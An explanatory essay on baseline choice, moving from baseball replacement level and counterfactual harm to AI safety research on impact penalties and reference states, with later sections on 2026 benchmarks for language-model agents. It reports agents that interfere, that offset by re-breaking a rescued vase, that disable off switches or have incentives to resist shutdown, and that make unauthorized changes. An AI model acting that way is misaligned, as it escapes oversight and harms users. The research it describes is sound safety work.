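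Players gain more from a replacement-level baseline the more they play, so using it instead of an average baseline changes their ranking as well as the zero point. FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* compares two hitters from 2012. Zack Cozart produced 8.1 runs fewer than an average hitter over 600 plate appearances, and Danny Worth produced 2.9 fewer over 90. Measured against the average, Worth had the better season, even though at Cozart's rate he would have been only 1.2 runs below average.

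Suppose instead that a replacement produces 20 runs fewer than an average player over 600 plate appearances, which is about two wins at ten runs per win. Over 90 plate appearances, the replacement would produce 3 runs fewer than average. Cozart is then 11.9 runs better than a replacement, and Worth is 0.1 runs better. This fits the sensible view that Cozart, who was good enough to play nearly every day, helped his team more.

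Gibson makes the opposite complaint about whole careers. Pete Rose, who had more plate appearances than anyone else in baseball history, ranks 40th among position players in career WAR but 134th in career WAA. Of his 79.7 wins above replacement, 50 are just the difference between an average player and a replacement over those seasons. Gibson thinks WAR is useful for decisions about replacing a player, but WAA better measures how well someone played. FanGraphs partly agrees, accepting that an average baseline makes sense for some questions, such as whether a part-time player who did well deserves to play more.

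Even for replacement decisions, the standard substitute may differ from the actual one. Gibson mentions Charlie Keller, who was good enough to start for other major-league teams, but whom the New York Yankees kept in the minor leagues for the 1938 season because they already had three starting outfielders. If one of those outfielders had been injured that year, the team could presumably have called up Keller and lost far fewer wins than the injured player's WAR suggests.

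### One doctor fewer

Someone who wants to know how many lives they would save as a doctor also has to choose a substitute. Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors, and without any of them 20,000 more people would die each year. That is an average of 20 lives per doctor, but one person's choice of career changes the number of doctors by at most one. With 999 doctors, the others would take over the most urgent patients and put off the least urgent, so perhaps only 3 more people would die each year.

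Even 3 lives a year is too high if the hospital would have hired someone else. If an ordinary applicant would have saved 2.5 lives a year in the same post, the difference is half a life a year. The removal baseline includes anyone who would have stepped in, so here it gives the same answer as the typical-agent baseline. The two differ only if the post would have stayed empty.

But the doctor's impact also depends on what the rejected applicant does next. If she takes another medical post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and saves 2.5 lives there, the country has gained a doctor and the figure goes back up to 3. If she gives up medicine, it stays at 0.5, plus whatever good she does in her new job. Whether the doctor gets so little credit therefore depends on how many suitable applicants and empty posts there are, which a comparison within one hospital leaves out.

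### Default actions and default utilities

Deciding whether someone suffered harm also requires a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a default action. They work out how the affected person would have fared under the default and count only the cases in which the person would have been better off:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

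Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus that of the default action. Separating benefit from harm matters because this difference can be the same for a treatment that never hurts anyone and one that kills people.

In their medical example, half of patients die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients in 100 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20, so 80 also survive. If surviving has utility 1 and dying 0, both treatments have an expected-utility difference of 0.3 compared with no treatment.

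Nobody who would have lived without treatment 1 dies under it, so its harm is 0 and its benefit is 0.3. Treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1 and its benefit is 0.4. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favor treatment 1.

The 10 is an assumption, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. It holds if the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't. The harm would be 0 if the drug killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only those who would have recovered. A trial comparing death rates would show the same 80% survival in all three cases.

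The harm also depends on the default. The second default in the table is treatment 1, which would be the default if clinical guidelines required it. The 0.16 figure assumes that the two treatments work independently of each other.

| What the doctor does | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gives treatment 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

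The 0.3 seems right for a doctor who ignores the guidelines, and the 0 to its left seems right for a passing stranger with no duty to treat anyone. Richens and colleagues use both examples and leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question.

Beckers and colleagues object to the whole approach because it implies that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so, the actual and default actions are identical, so the harm is zero. But the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident.

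One definition of harm uses a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person counts as badly off. An action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug for an illness and the patient has a bad reaction to it. The reaction has utility 0.1, and the untreated illness and the default both have utility 0.7. The doctor harmed the patient, because the reaction is below the default and not prescribing the drug would have left the patient at 0.7.

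Richens and colleagues reply that a harm of zero means only that the action is no worse than itself. They say that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare it with no treatment, which gives a harm of 0.6. This seems right to me, but only for the question of whether the drug did damage. The guidelines are the right default for judging whether the doctor did the job badly.

Comparing an outcome with a default can miss a harm that someone else makes up for. Suppose Alice steals $50 from Bob's account, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. If the default is Bob's starting balance, he isn't below it, so by this definition the theft didn't harm him. Richens and colleagues, who use a version of this example, instead hold Eve's gift fixed and ask what Bob would have had without the theft, which gives a harm of $50. Beckers and colleagues are wary of this technique because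 someone who can choose which consequences to hold fixed can influence the result.

The two definitions can disagree even when everyone accepts the facts. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. The system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond to an alert, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. The utilities are 1 for being unhurt, 0.5 for hitting the fence, and 0 for hitting the other car. If the default action is to do nothing, steering into the fence has a benefit of 0.5 and no harm.

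With a default utility of 1, the system harmed Bob. His utility is below the default, and Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Bob never hit the other car, he would have been unhurt without the fence. They add that this isn't "strict" harm, because the real alternative was worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have steered around the car if the system had alerted him. If he is right, and we add an alert to the list of possible actions, the harm becomes strict.

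### When the standard moves

One objection to the typical-agent baseline is that a system's score can change when the system doesn't. When FanGraphs raised its replacement level, Luis Aparicio's career total fell from 63.5 wins to 49.3, although he had retired long before. In the greenhouse, the plants are fine on 70 nights out of 80 with the controller, but its expected-utility difference is 3/8 if the usual arrangement is no heating and −1/16 once thermostats are common.

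A baseline set by the typical agent rises as general practice improves, so it can hide a large effect. If every greenhouse has an ordinary thermostat, each thermostat's difference from the typical one is zero, even though the plants are fine on 75 nights out of 80 with thermostats and would be fine on only 40 without them. If an official took the zeros to mean that thermostats were useless and banned them, each greenhouse would lose 35 good nights.

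But a gardener choosing between the controller and a thermostat at the same price needs only the −1/16. The removal baseline leads to the same choice, since the controller gains 3/8 over an unheated greenhouse and the thermostat gains 7/16, which is 1/16 more. Any fixed baseline cancels out when we subtract one option's expected-utility difference from another's. Comparing with the typical agent gives the result of that subtraction directly.

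This comparison works only if the substitute is available, which is why FanGraphs uses players a team could get for almost nothing as its baseline. If the shop has sold out of thermostats, the gardener is choosing between the controller and an unheated greenhouse, and the right figure is 3/8.

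## Three reference states for penalizing an AI's side effects

If a gardener picks the wrong baseline, the resulting number is misleading, but the greenhouse's temperature doesn't change. The choice matters more when developers train an AI to keep the number small, because the AI then learns whatever behavior brings the outcome closer to the baseline. Researchers face this choice when they try to prevent side effects, the changes an AI makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. They usually call the baseline a reference state.

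### What a task reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. The reward gives no weight to anything else, so the robot would accept a lot of damage for a slightly faster delivery, and it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

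An impact penalty replaces the list of accidents with one general deduction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the reference state at that moment. The deviation measure d gives the distance between sₜ₊₁ and s′ₜ₊₁, and β is a weight.

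The weight lets the agent make changes that the task requires. Suppose the weighted penalty for breaking something is 10 points. If the extra time to walk around the vase loses the agent only 2 points, it walks around the vase. If the task is to make an omelette and success earns 50 points, the agent still breaks the eggs.

The reference state and the deviation measure d are separate choices, and either can go wrong. In a greenhouse, d could be the difference in temperature or the number of dead plants, and either can be used with any reference state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is always changing if the description of the room records each blade's position, but unchanging if it records only that the fan is on.

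### A world where nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty for AIs powerful enough to make an innocent goal dangerous. An AI that filters spam could do the job completely by shutting down the internet. They give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

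Armstrong and Levinstein use a removal baseline, the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To give this world a definite probability, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares its predictions for the world given that the signal gets through (X) with its predictions given that it doesn't (¬X). One difficulty is that people who saw the signal fail would probably try again, so the world given ¬X would soon contain the AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting other methods to stop the AI from taking later attempts into account.

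Every action changes something, if only the positions of some atoms, so the two worlds are never identical. To ignore trivial differences, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a list of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible set of values for the whole list, the impact is

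R = the largest value, over all V, of | P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X) |

Using probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. If the AI makes a voter's breakfast and the voter's mood then decides a close election, the effect is huge, but the two probabilities are almost equal because the AI could not have predicted it.

Suppose the list for the greenhouse contains only one item, whether the temperature stays in range. Then R = 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8, which equals the controller's expected-utility difference against the removal baseline. The penalty therefore applies to the effect the gardener paid for.

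The obvious remedy is to start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe because the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The greenhouse shows how this can happen. If the controller works on a fraction f of nights and leaves the heater off on the others, then u = 1/2 + 3f/8 and R = 3f/8, so

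U = 1/2 + (1 − μ) × 3f/8

The best f jumps from 1 to 0 as μ rises past 1, so no value of μ makes the controller prefer a small amount of heating.

Another remedy is to exclude the wanted result from the comparison. Suppose that whenever the plants are fine in the morning, the gardener announces it, and R compares only worlds that contain the announcement. The plants have survived in both worlds, so keeping them warm adds nothing to R, but a power cut that the controller caused in the village would still add to it. Armstrong and Levinstein want the announcement to be reasonably likely without the AI, so that the comparison is with a fairly ordinary world. In the greenhouse, its probability is 1/2. In one of their examples, an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the announcement is that this stock did better than all the others, which a random pick would achieve one time in 1,000.

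Armstrong and Levinstein did not test any of this. Their R also depends on the AI's predictions about the whole world, and they worry about what happens if the AI modifies the part of itself that makes those predictions.

### Three reference states

Later researchers applied impact penalties to agents in small simulated worlds, where they could calculate the reference state exactly. They assumed that the agent has a no-op, and they replaced the world without the AI with one where the agent is present but takes only the no-op. Three reference states were in use by 2019:

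starting-state baseline: s′ₜ = s₀

inaction baseline: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾

stepwise inaction baseline: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

The state s₀ is the environment when the agent began. In the other two states, the number in brackets is the time at which the agent stops acting and starts taking the no-op. In sₜ⁽⁰⁾ the agent has taken only no-ops since the beginning, and in sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ it has taken all its actual actions except the last, which is replaced by a no-op.

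Suppose the greenhouse is at 20°C at dusk, when the controller begins, and at 16°C at two in the morning. If the controller had sent no commands, the heater would have stayed off and the temperature would be 3°C. Without its last command, which turned the heater up, the temperature would be 14°C. If d is the difference in degrees, the penalty depends heavily on the reference state, because d is 4 relative to the starting state, 13 relative to the state with no commands, and 2 relative to the state without the last command.

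| Reference state | Temperature in the reference state | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 20°C | 4 |
| Inaction | 3°C | 13 |
| Stepwise inaction | 14°C | 2 |

Amodei and colleagues had already described versions of the first two baselines and a fault in each. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state will resist every change, including natural ones and those that people make. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing avoids this, but suddenly stopping isn't always harmless, for example if a robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested replacing inaction with a policy that is known to be safe but not very good at the task.

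### How far from the reference state

Krakovna and colleagues compared several deviation measures they built from the reachability R(x; y), which is how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. (This R is unrelated to the impact R above.) In the undiscounted version, R(x; y) is the highest probability of eventually reaching y from x under any policy. In the discounted version, each step taken to reach y multiplies R(x; y) by 0.99.

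The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which represents how hard it is to return to the reference state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

Relative reachability avoids this by looking at all the states the agent could still get to:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all states s of max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

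Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. From the reference state, with both intact, an agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted deviation is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

The third measure, attainable utility, uses a set of reward functions in place of the states. It averages the change in the maximum reward the agent could earn from each function.

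### The sushi belt

The first of two conveyor-belt environments is a sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square to the right along a belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by stepping into the dish's square, which pushes the sushi off the belt, or by an equally long route that leaves the sushi alone.

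With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi away from the customer. The starting state contains a dish of sushi, and once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Relative reachability counts those lost states as a deviation, even though the agent didn't cause the loss. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, the sushi survives and the penalty is smaller. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. In the greenhouse, a controller with this penalty could reduce the penalty by closing a vent that the gardener had opened.

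The inaction baseline removes the incentive to stop the person from eating the sushi. The person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing, so the reference state has no sushi either, and letting the person eat adds nothing to the penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline works for the same reason.

A score of 1 is the best possible behavior, and 0 is the behavior the environment was designed to detect. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. With the other two baselines, every penalty scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route and usually took the harmless one.

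Even with the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty didn't cause interference, but only because it had no influence on the agent's choices. The agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1.

### The vase belt

The second environment replaces the sushi with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. An agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone. With the inaction baseline, many agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put it back to break.

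Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent rescues the vase at step 3. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken at step 5, so the reference state contains a broken vase from step 6 onward. Suppose also that the agent loses 1 point for each of those later steps on which the real vase is still intact. If it leaves the vase on the floor, it loses 15 points and finishes with 50 − 15 = 35. If it puts the vase back in time for it to break at the end of step 8, it loses only 3 points and finishes with 47. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

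Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. The agent collects its 50 points before it returns the vase, and it loses no reward by moving, so even a tiny penalty for the intact vase is enough incentive to put it back. A greenhouse controller that earns its reward at the gardener's morning inspection would have the same incentive to let the greenhouse cool to 3°C afterwards.

The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action only once. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for the rescue, because the vase would later have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step. Detecting this difference requires running both cases forward far enough to include the fall. On the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so the agent loses no more points for leaving it there. Putting it back would be a new change and would lose the agent another 5 points. The agent finishes with 45 points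 if it leaves the vase and 40 if it puts it back.

Whether offsetting occurs with the inaction baseline also depends on the deviation measure. Once the vase has broken in the reference state, the real agent is still a few steps away from any state with a broken vase. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state four steps away has a reachability of about 0.96, compared with 1 from the reference state. Discounted relative reachability counts this difference as a loss, so it penalizes the agent for having saved the vase. The undiscounted version does not count a delay of a few steps, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

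### Which combinations worked

Krakovna and colleagues also used an environment in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because it gives the maximum penalty for moving the box in either direction. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

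| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails on the box | Fails on the box, and on the vase if discounted | Fails on the box |
| Relative reachability | Fails on the sushi | Fails on the vase, except when undiscounted and counting only losses | Works on all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails on the sushi | Usually fails on the vase | Works on all three |

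The exception in the middle column comes at a cost, because a penalty that ignores every reversible change can't discourage any of them.

The failures in this table are stronger evidence than the successes. For each penalty and environment, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behavior, as measured by a score hidden from the agent. A 0 means none of the eight values worked, while a 1 means only that at least one did, and a designer who can't see the hidden score would have to find that value some other way. The agents also had a perfect simulation of what would happen if they did nothing.

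The environments also isolate the incentive without measuring its strength. The agent gave up no reward by taking the sushi or breaking the vase, so even a very small penalty determines what it does. If interfering had meant a long detour, the agent might not have done it.

### Attainable utility and five tests

The stepwise inaction baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Krakovna and colleagues then adopted a variant of it in a revision of their paper. Turner and colleagues named their own method attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn from the i-th one after taking action a in state s:

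penalty = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

The designer doesn't have to know which auxiliary rewards matter. Spilling paint on a factory floor makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs a clean floor, so the damage tends to show up even when the reward functions are randomly generated. In experiments, five random functions were enough.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that would soon be switched off could collect more of every auxiliary reward by disabling the switch. If only losses counted, the agent would not be penalized for doing so.

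The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total auxiliary reward the agent could earn after the no-op, then multiply by a weight λ. In most of their environments, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals that total, so the ratio is 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ. At their default λ of 0.67 it still gains 0.33, but above λ = 1 it never finishes the task.

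They tested the method in five small grid worlds. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Each agent with a penalty used attainable utility, except the one in the last row.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
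| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability with inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An agent with no penalty passes the vase and pallet tests because it gains nothing by breaking the vase or stopping the pallet, so the penalty caused the side effects in those tests.

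With the starting-state baseline, the agent from Turner and colleagues disabled the off switch unless λ was above 1. But in the same kind of environment, the agent from Krakovna and colleagues left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline. The weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues chose the best β for each environment, while Turner and colleagues kept λ at 0.67 when they compared baselines.

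Turner and colleagues see each reference state as an assumption about why the present state of the world is worth protecting. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that things are already arranged well when the agent arrives. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will arrange them well if the agent doesn't interfere. For the stepwise inaction baseline, it is that people and other processes keep responding to what the agent does, so the current world, including those responses, is the right place to start from.

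### When doing nothing has many outcomes

In these grid worlds, doing nothing leads to exactly one state at each moment. To test agents in less predictable surroundings, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built an environment from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns, and fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward lie in its way. Some levels also contain spawners, cells that create living neighbors at random.

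A single inaction state is unusable here. Suppose a cell near a spawner is alive half the time, whatever the agent does. If we compare a snapshot of the real grid with one from a grid where the agent did nothing, the cell will differ half the time, and the agent will be penalized even if it never touched the cell. Even without spawners, a tiny uncertainty about the starting state can grow until the later state could be almost anything.

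SafeLife therefore compares two distributions. After the agent finishes at time t, the program lets the grid keep running and records 1,000 states, then does the same with a copy in which the agent never acted. For each cell, it calculates the fraction of states in which the cell is alive. It then measures how far living cells would have to move to turn one set of fractions into the other. In the example, both fractions are close to 1/2, and with 1,000 independent snapshots they would typically differ by about 0.02. Across a whole board, an untouched random region still shows a deviation of about 10% of its average number of living cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so halving it requires four times as many.

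Wainwright and Eckersley used this baseline only to grade agents. It requires a full simulation of the world without the agent, and an agent trained on the grading rule might learn the rule without learning to avoid side effects in general. For training, they tried a simple starting-state penalty, which penalizes the agent for every cell that differs from its starting value.

The penalty worked poorly. In levels where nothing changed by itself, a moderate penalty reduced side effects somewhat, but larger ones led agents to do nothing. In levels with spawners, the new cells kept adding to the penalty even though the agent hadn't caused them. When little else was nearby, an agent trained this way would destroy the spawners, which is also interference. Wainwright and Eckersley called the choice of baseline for training an unsolved problem.

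### Checking language model agents against a list

Much of this work remained in small simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that exact relative reachability is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world, because it compares every pair of states. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the proposals and found that low impact was still hard to define formally. Newer methods still build on the penalty from Turner and colleagues. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the penalty's auxiliary rewards with the scores of several overseers and compares each action with doing nothing or deferring.

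According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents, with less work on training. Many of these tests use the starting state as the baseline. *Agent-Diff* (2026) runs each task in an isolated copy of a business system and compares the system's records before and after. The task's author lists the changes the task requires, and the agent fails if the comparison shows any other addition, deletion or edit.

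The starting state is a safer baseline here than on the sushi belt because almost nothing besides the agent acts on the isolated copy. If the agent did nothing, the records would barely change, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are nearly the same. The exceptions are values that change by themselves. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a similar test that uses a list of such columns to exclude them before comparing. Without the list, the test counts too much damage, which its designers prefer to counting too little.

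*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares the database before and after. Its main measure counts a loss only if the planted test records are still missing or altered after an attempt to recover them. This is close to undiscounted reachability, since it ignores repairable damage.

Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list everything a robot must not break. These tests instead list the few records that an agent may change and treat everything else as off limits, which is much easier.

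Comparing the state before and after a task can't detect a change that the agent makes and then reverses, such as canceling a meeting and restoring it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead checks every change the agent makes against the changes the user authorized. The test has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of 2,211 runs with 11 language models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorized change. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%.

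Most of the gap between success and good behavior comes from ambiguous requests. If a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there are two such emails, the agent may not change anything under the test's rules until it asks which one the user means. Agents acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

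The rates also depend on who draws the boundary. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people checked a sample and had a clear majority view on 78 changes, agreeing with the test on 72 of them. They had no majority view on some others.

Penalizing side effects can still make language model agents more cautious. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do one another favors that can harm an absent team. The researchers subtracted points for harmful favors, which required no reference state because the penalty applied directly to the harm. The share of favors that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of requested favors that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

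## Delayed effects and the dispute over which reference state is best

By 2020, AI safety researchers generally considered the stepwise inaction baseline the best of the three reference states, because in the grid worlds it gave agents no reason to interfere or to offset. But it assumes inaction only in place of the agent's latest action, so it can miss delayed harm from earlier ones.

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high building, and the vase takes four steps to reach the ground. On the step when the agent lets go, the vase is intact in both the real state and the reference state. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the reference state also contains a broken vase and the deviation is zero. If d counts broken vases, the agent never receives a penalty.

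The usual repair is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. For each action a, the program runs two simulations from the state just before the action and compares where they end:

deviation = d( state after a and then N − 1 no-ops ; state after N no-ops )

With N = 5, the vase breaks in the simulation that starts with the drop and stays intact in the other, so the agent loses points as soon as it lets go. With N = 3, the vase is still falling when the simulation stops, so the agent loses nothing. As Naiff and Goel point out, the designer has to choose a window long enough to include the delayed effects. The agent also needs a model that predicts how its surroundings will change while it is idle.

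### The open door and the red light

Rollouts don't fix every case. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gave the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, an open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. With a rollout, the agent may lose points for opening the door, since strangers could walk in, but it can't avoid that loss by closing the door afterwards.

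Her other case is a car that earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. It starts at rest in state s₀. Accelerating takes it to s₁, where it travels at constant speed toward a red light while a pedestrian crosses the road. If it does nothing in s₁, it hits the pedestrian (s₂) and then carries on (s₃). To avoid this, it must brake (s₄) and accelerate again when the road is clear (s₅).

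Suppose the car earns 100 points for reaching B, the penalty for a dead pedestrian is 50, the penalty for stopping is 1 because of the delay, and the car's own position doesn't count as a side effect. At s₀, the pedestrian survives in the rollout for doing nothing but dies in the rollout for accelerating, because in that rollout the car does nothing after it accelerates. The car therefore loses 50 points for setting off, whatever it does later.

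At s₁, the pedestrian's death is already the default outcome. If the car keeps rolling, the outcome matches the reference state and the car loses no more points. If it brakes, the pedestrian survives, which differs from the reference state. A penalty that counts changes in either direction, such as attainable utility, subtracts another 50 points for braking. A penalty that counts only losses subtracts nothing, but the car still loses points for the delay.

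In the inaction baseline's reference state, the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive. The car loses 50 points if it runs the light and nothing if it stops.

| Reference state | Total if the car runs the light | Total if it stops and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, counting any change | 50 | −1 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 50 | 49 |
| Inaction | 50 | 99 |

With the stepwise inaction baseline, a heavier penalty doesn't make the car brake. If the penalty for a death were 150 points, the car would score −50 by running the light and less than that by stopping, so it would stay at A and score 0. With the inaction baseline, it would still drive to B, stop at the light, and score 99.

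The greenhouse controller has the same problem on a mild night. It sets the heater to full power at dusk, and the rollout predicts that the plants will overheat by morning. Suppose the penalty for this is 10 points. If the controller turns the heater down at nine, the plants survive, but the default is now that they overheat, so a penalty that counts any change takes another 10 points. The controller therefore scores 10 points lower for saving the plants than for letting them overheat.

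Part of the trouble is that the rollout allows no further actions after the first. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) compares this with an agent that may jump but can't plan its landing, and suggests simulating the agent's own policy instead. A car that was going to brake would then lose nothing at s₀. But when it reached s₁, it would still lose nothing by running the light and a point by braking. A program that learns the best action in each state separately would therefore learn to run the light, and the simulation at s₀ would again predict a death.

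Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal, commented that the red light example shows a need for more knowledge of meaning, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should make this distinction. A death removes more options than a startled pigeon, so measures based on reachability or attainable utility already penalize it more. The reference state, in her view, should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small. She did accept that penalties probably need some knowledge of meaning.

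According to Krakovna, these cases come from a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and removing the incentive to offset. An agent that has started a delayed effect can prevent it only by undoing its own work, as the car does when it brakes. The stepwise inaction baseline gives no credit for undoing anything. This is right for the vase on the conveyor belt, because the rescue was the purpose of the task, but wrong for the door, because the agent opened it only to get somewhere else. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but brings back interference.

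### Changing the reward or restarting the baseline

Krakovna prefers to return to the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and rely on the task reward to discourage the harmful kind. In the conveyor-belt experiment, the agent put the vase back because it had already collected its 50 points. Suppose instead that it earns 3 points on every step on which the vase is intact. As before, the episode lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at the end of step 5, and each later step with an intact vase costs 1 point. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, it earns 60 points, loses 15 and finishes with 45. If it puts the vase back to break at the end of step 8, it earns 24, loses 3 and finishes with 21.

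The reward for each step has to be larger than the penalty for each step. If the reward were half a point per step, the agent would finish with −5 by leaving the vase on the floor, 1 by putting it back, and 2.5 by never touching it. The designer also has to know which states count as completing the task. Krakovna thinks this is a reasonable demand, because a task reward is supposed to describe what the agent should do, and only the list of things it shouldn't do is hopelessly long. The agent gets no reward for leaving the front door open, so it closes the door on its way to the store.

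Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state despite its side effects. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns its reward gradually, as a greenhouse controller might. An agent that keeps earning reward also has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The vase agent gains a net 2 points on each step after the fifth, so it loses 20 points if someone switches it off after step 10.

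Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent may undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The vase stays whole because the agent achieved its goal of taking it off the belt, so the agent must not break it. Opening the door is a step towards reaching the store, not a result of arriving there, so the agent may close it. This method requires a correct graph of the environment, and they leave open how it would work for tasks without a goal state.

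For cases where nobody can write a suitable reward, Krakovna proposes restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. The reference state is then the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since its last reward. The vase agent earns its reward when the vase leaves the belt, so its reference state then has the vase safe on the floor, and putting it back on the belt is penalized. The agent on its way to the store earns nothing until it arrives, so its reference state still has the house door closed.

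This assumes that rewards are rare and come only for real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress, and each would restart the baseline. For example, a controller that earned a point for every minute in range would restart its baseline every minute, which is almost the same as using the stepwise inaction baseline. A restart also makes any harmful process already under way part of the new default, so Krakovna would still use rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode.

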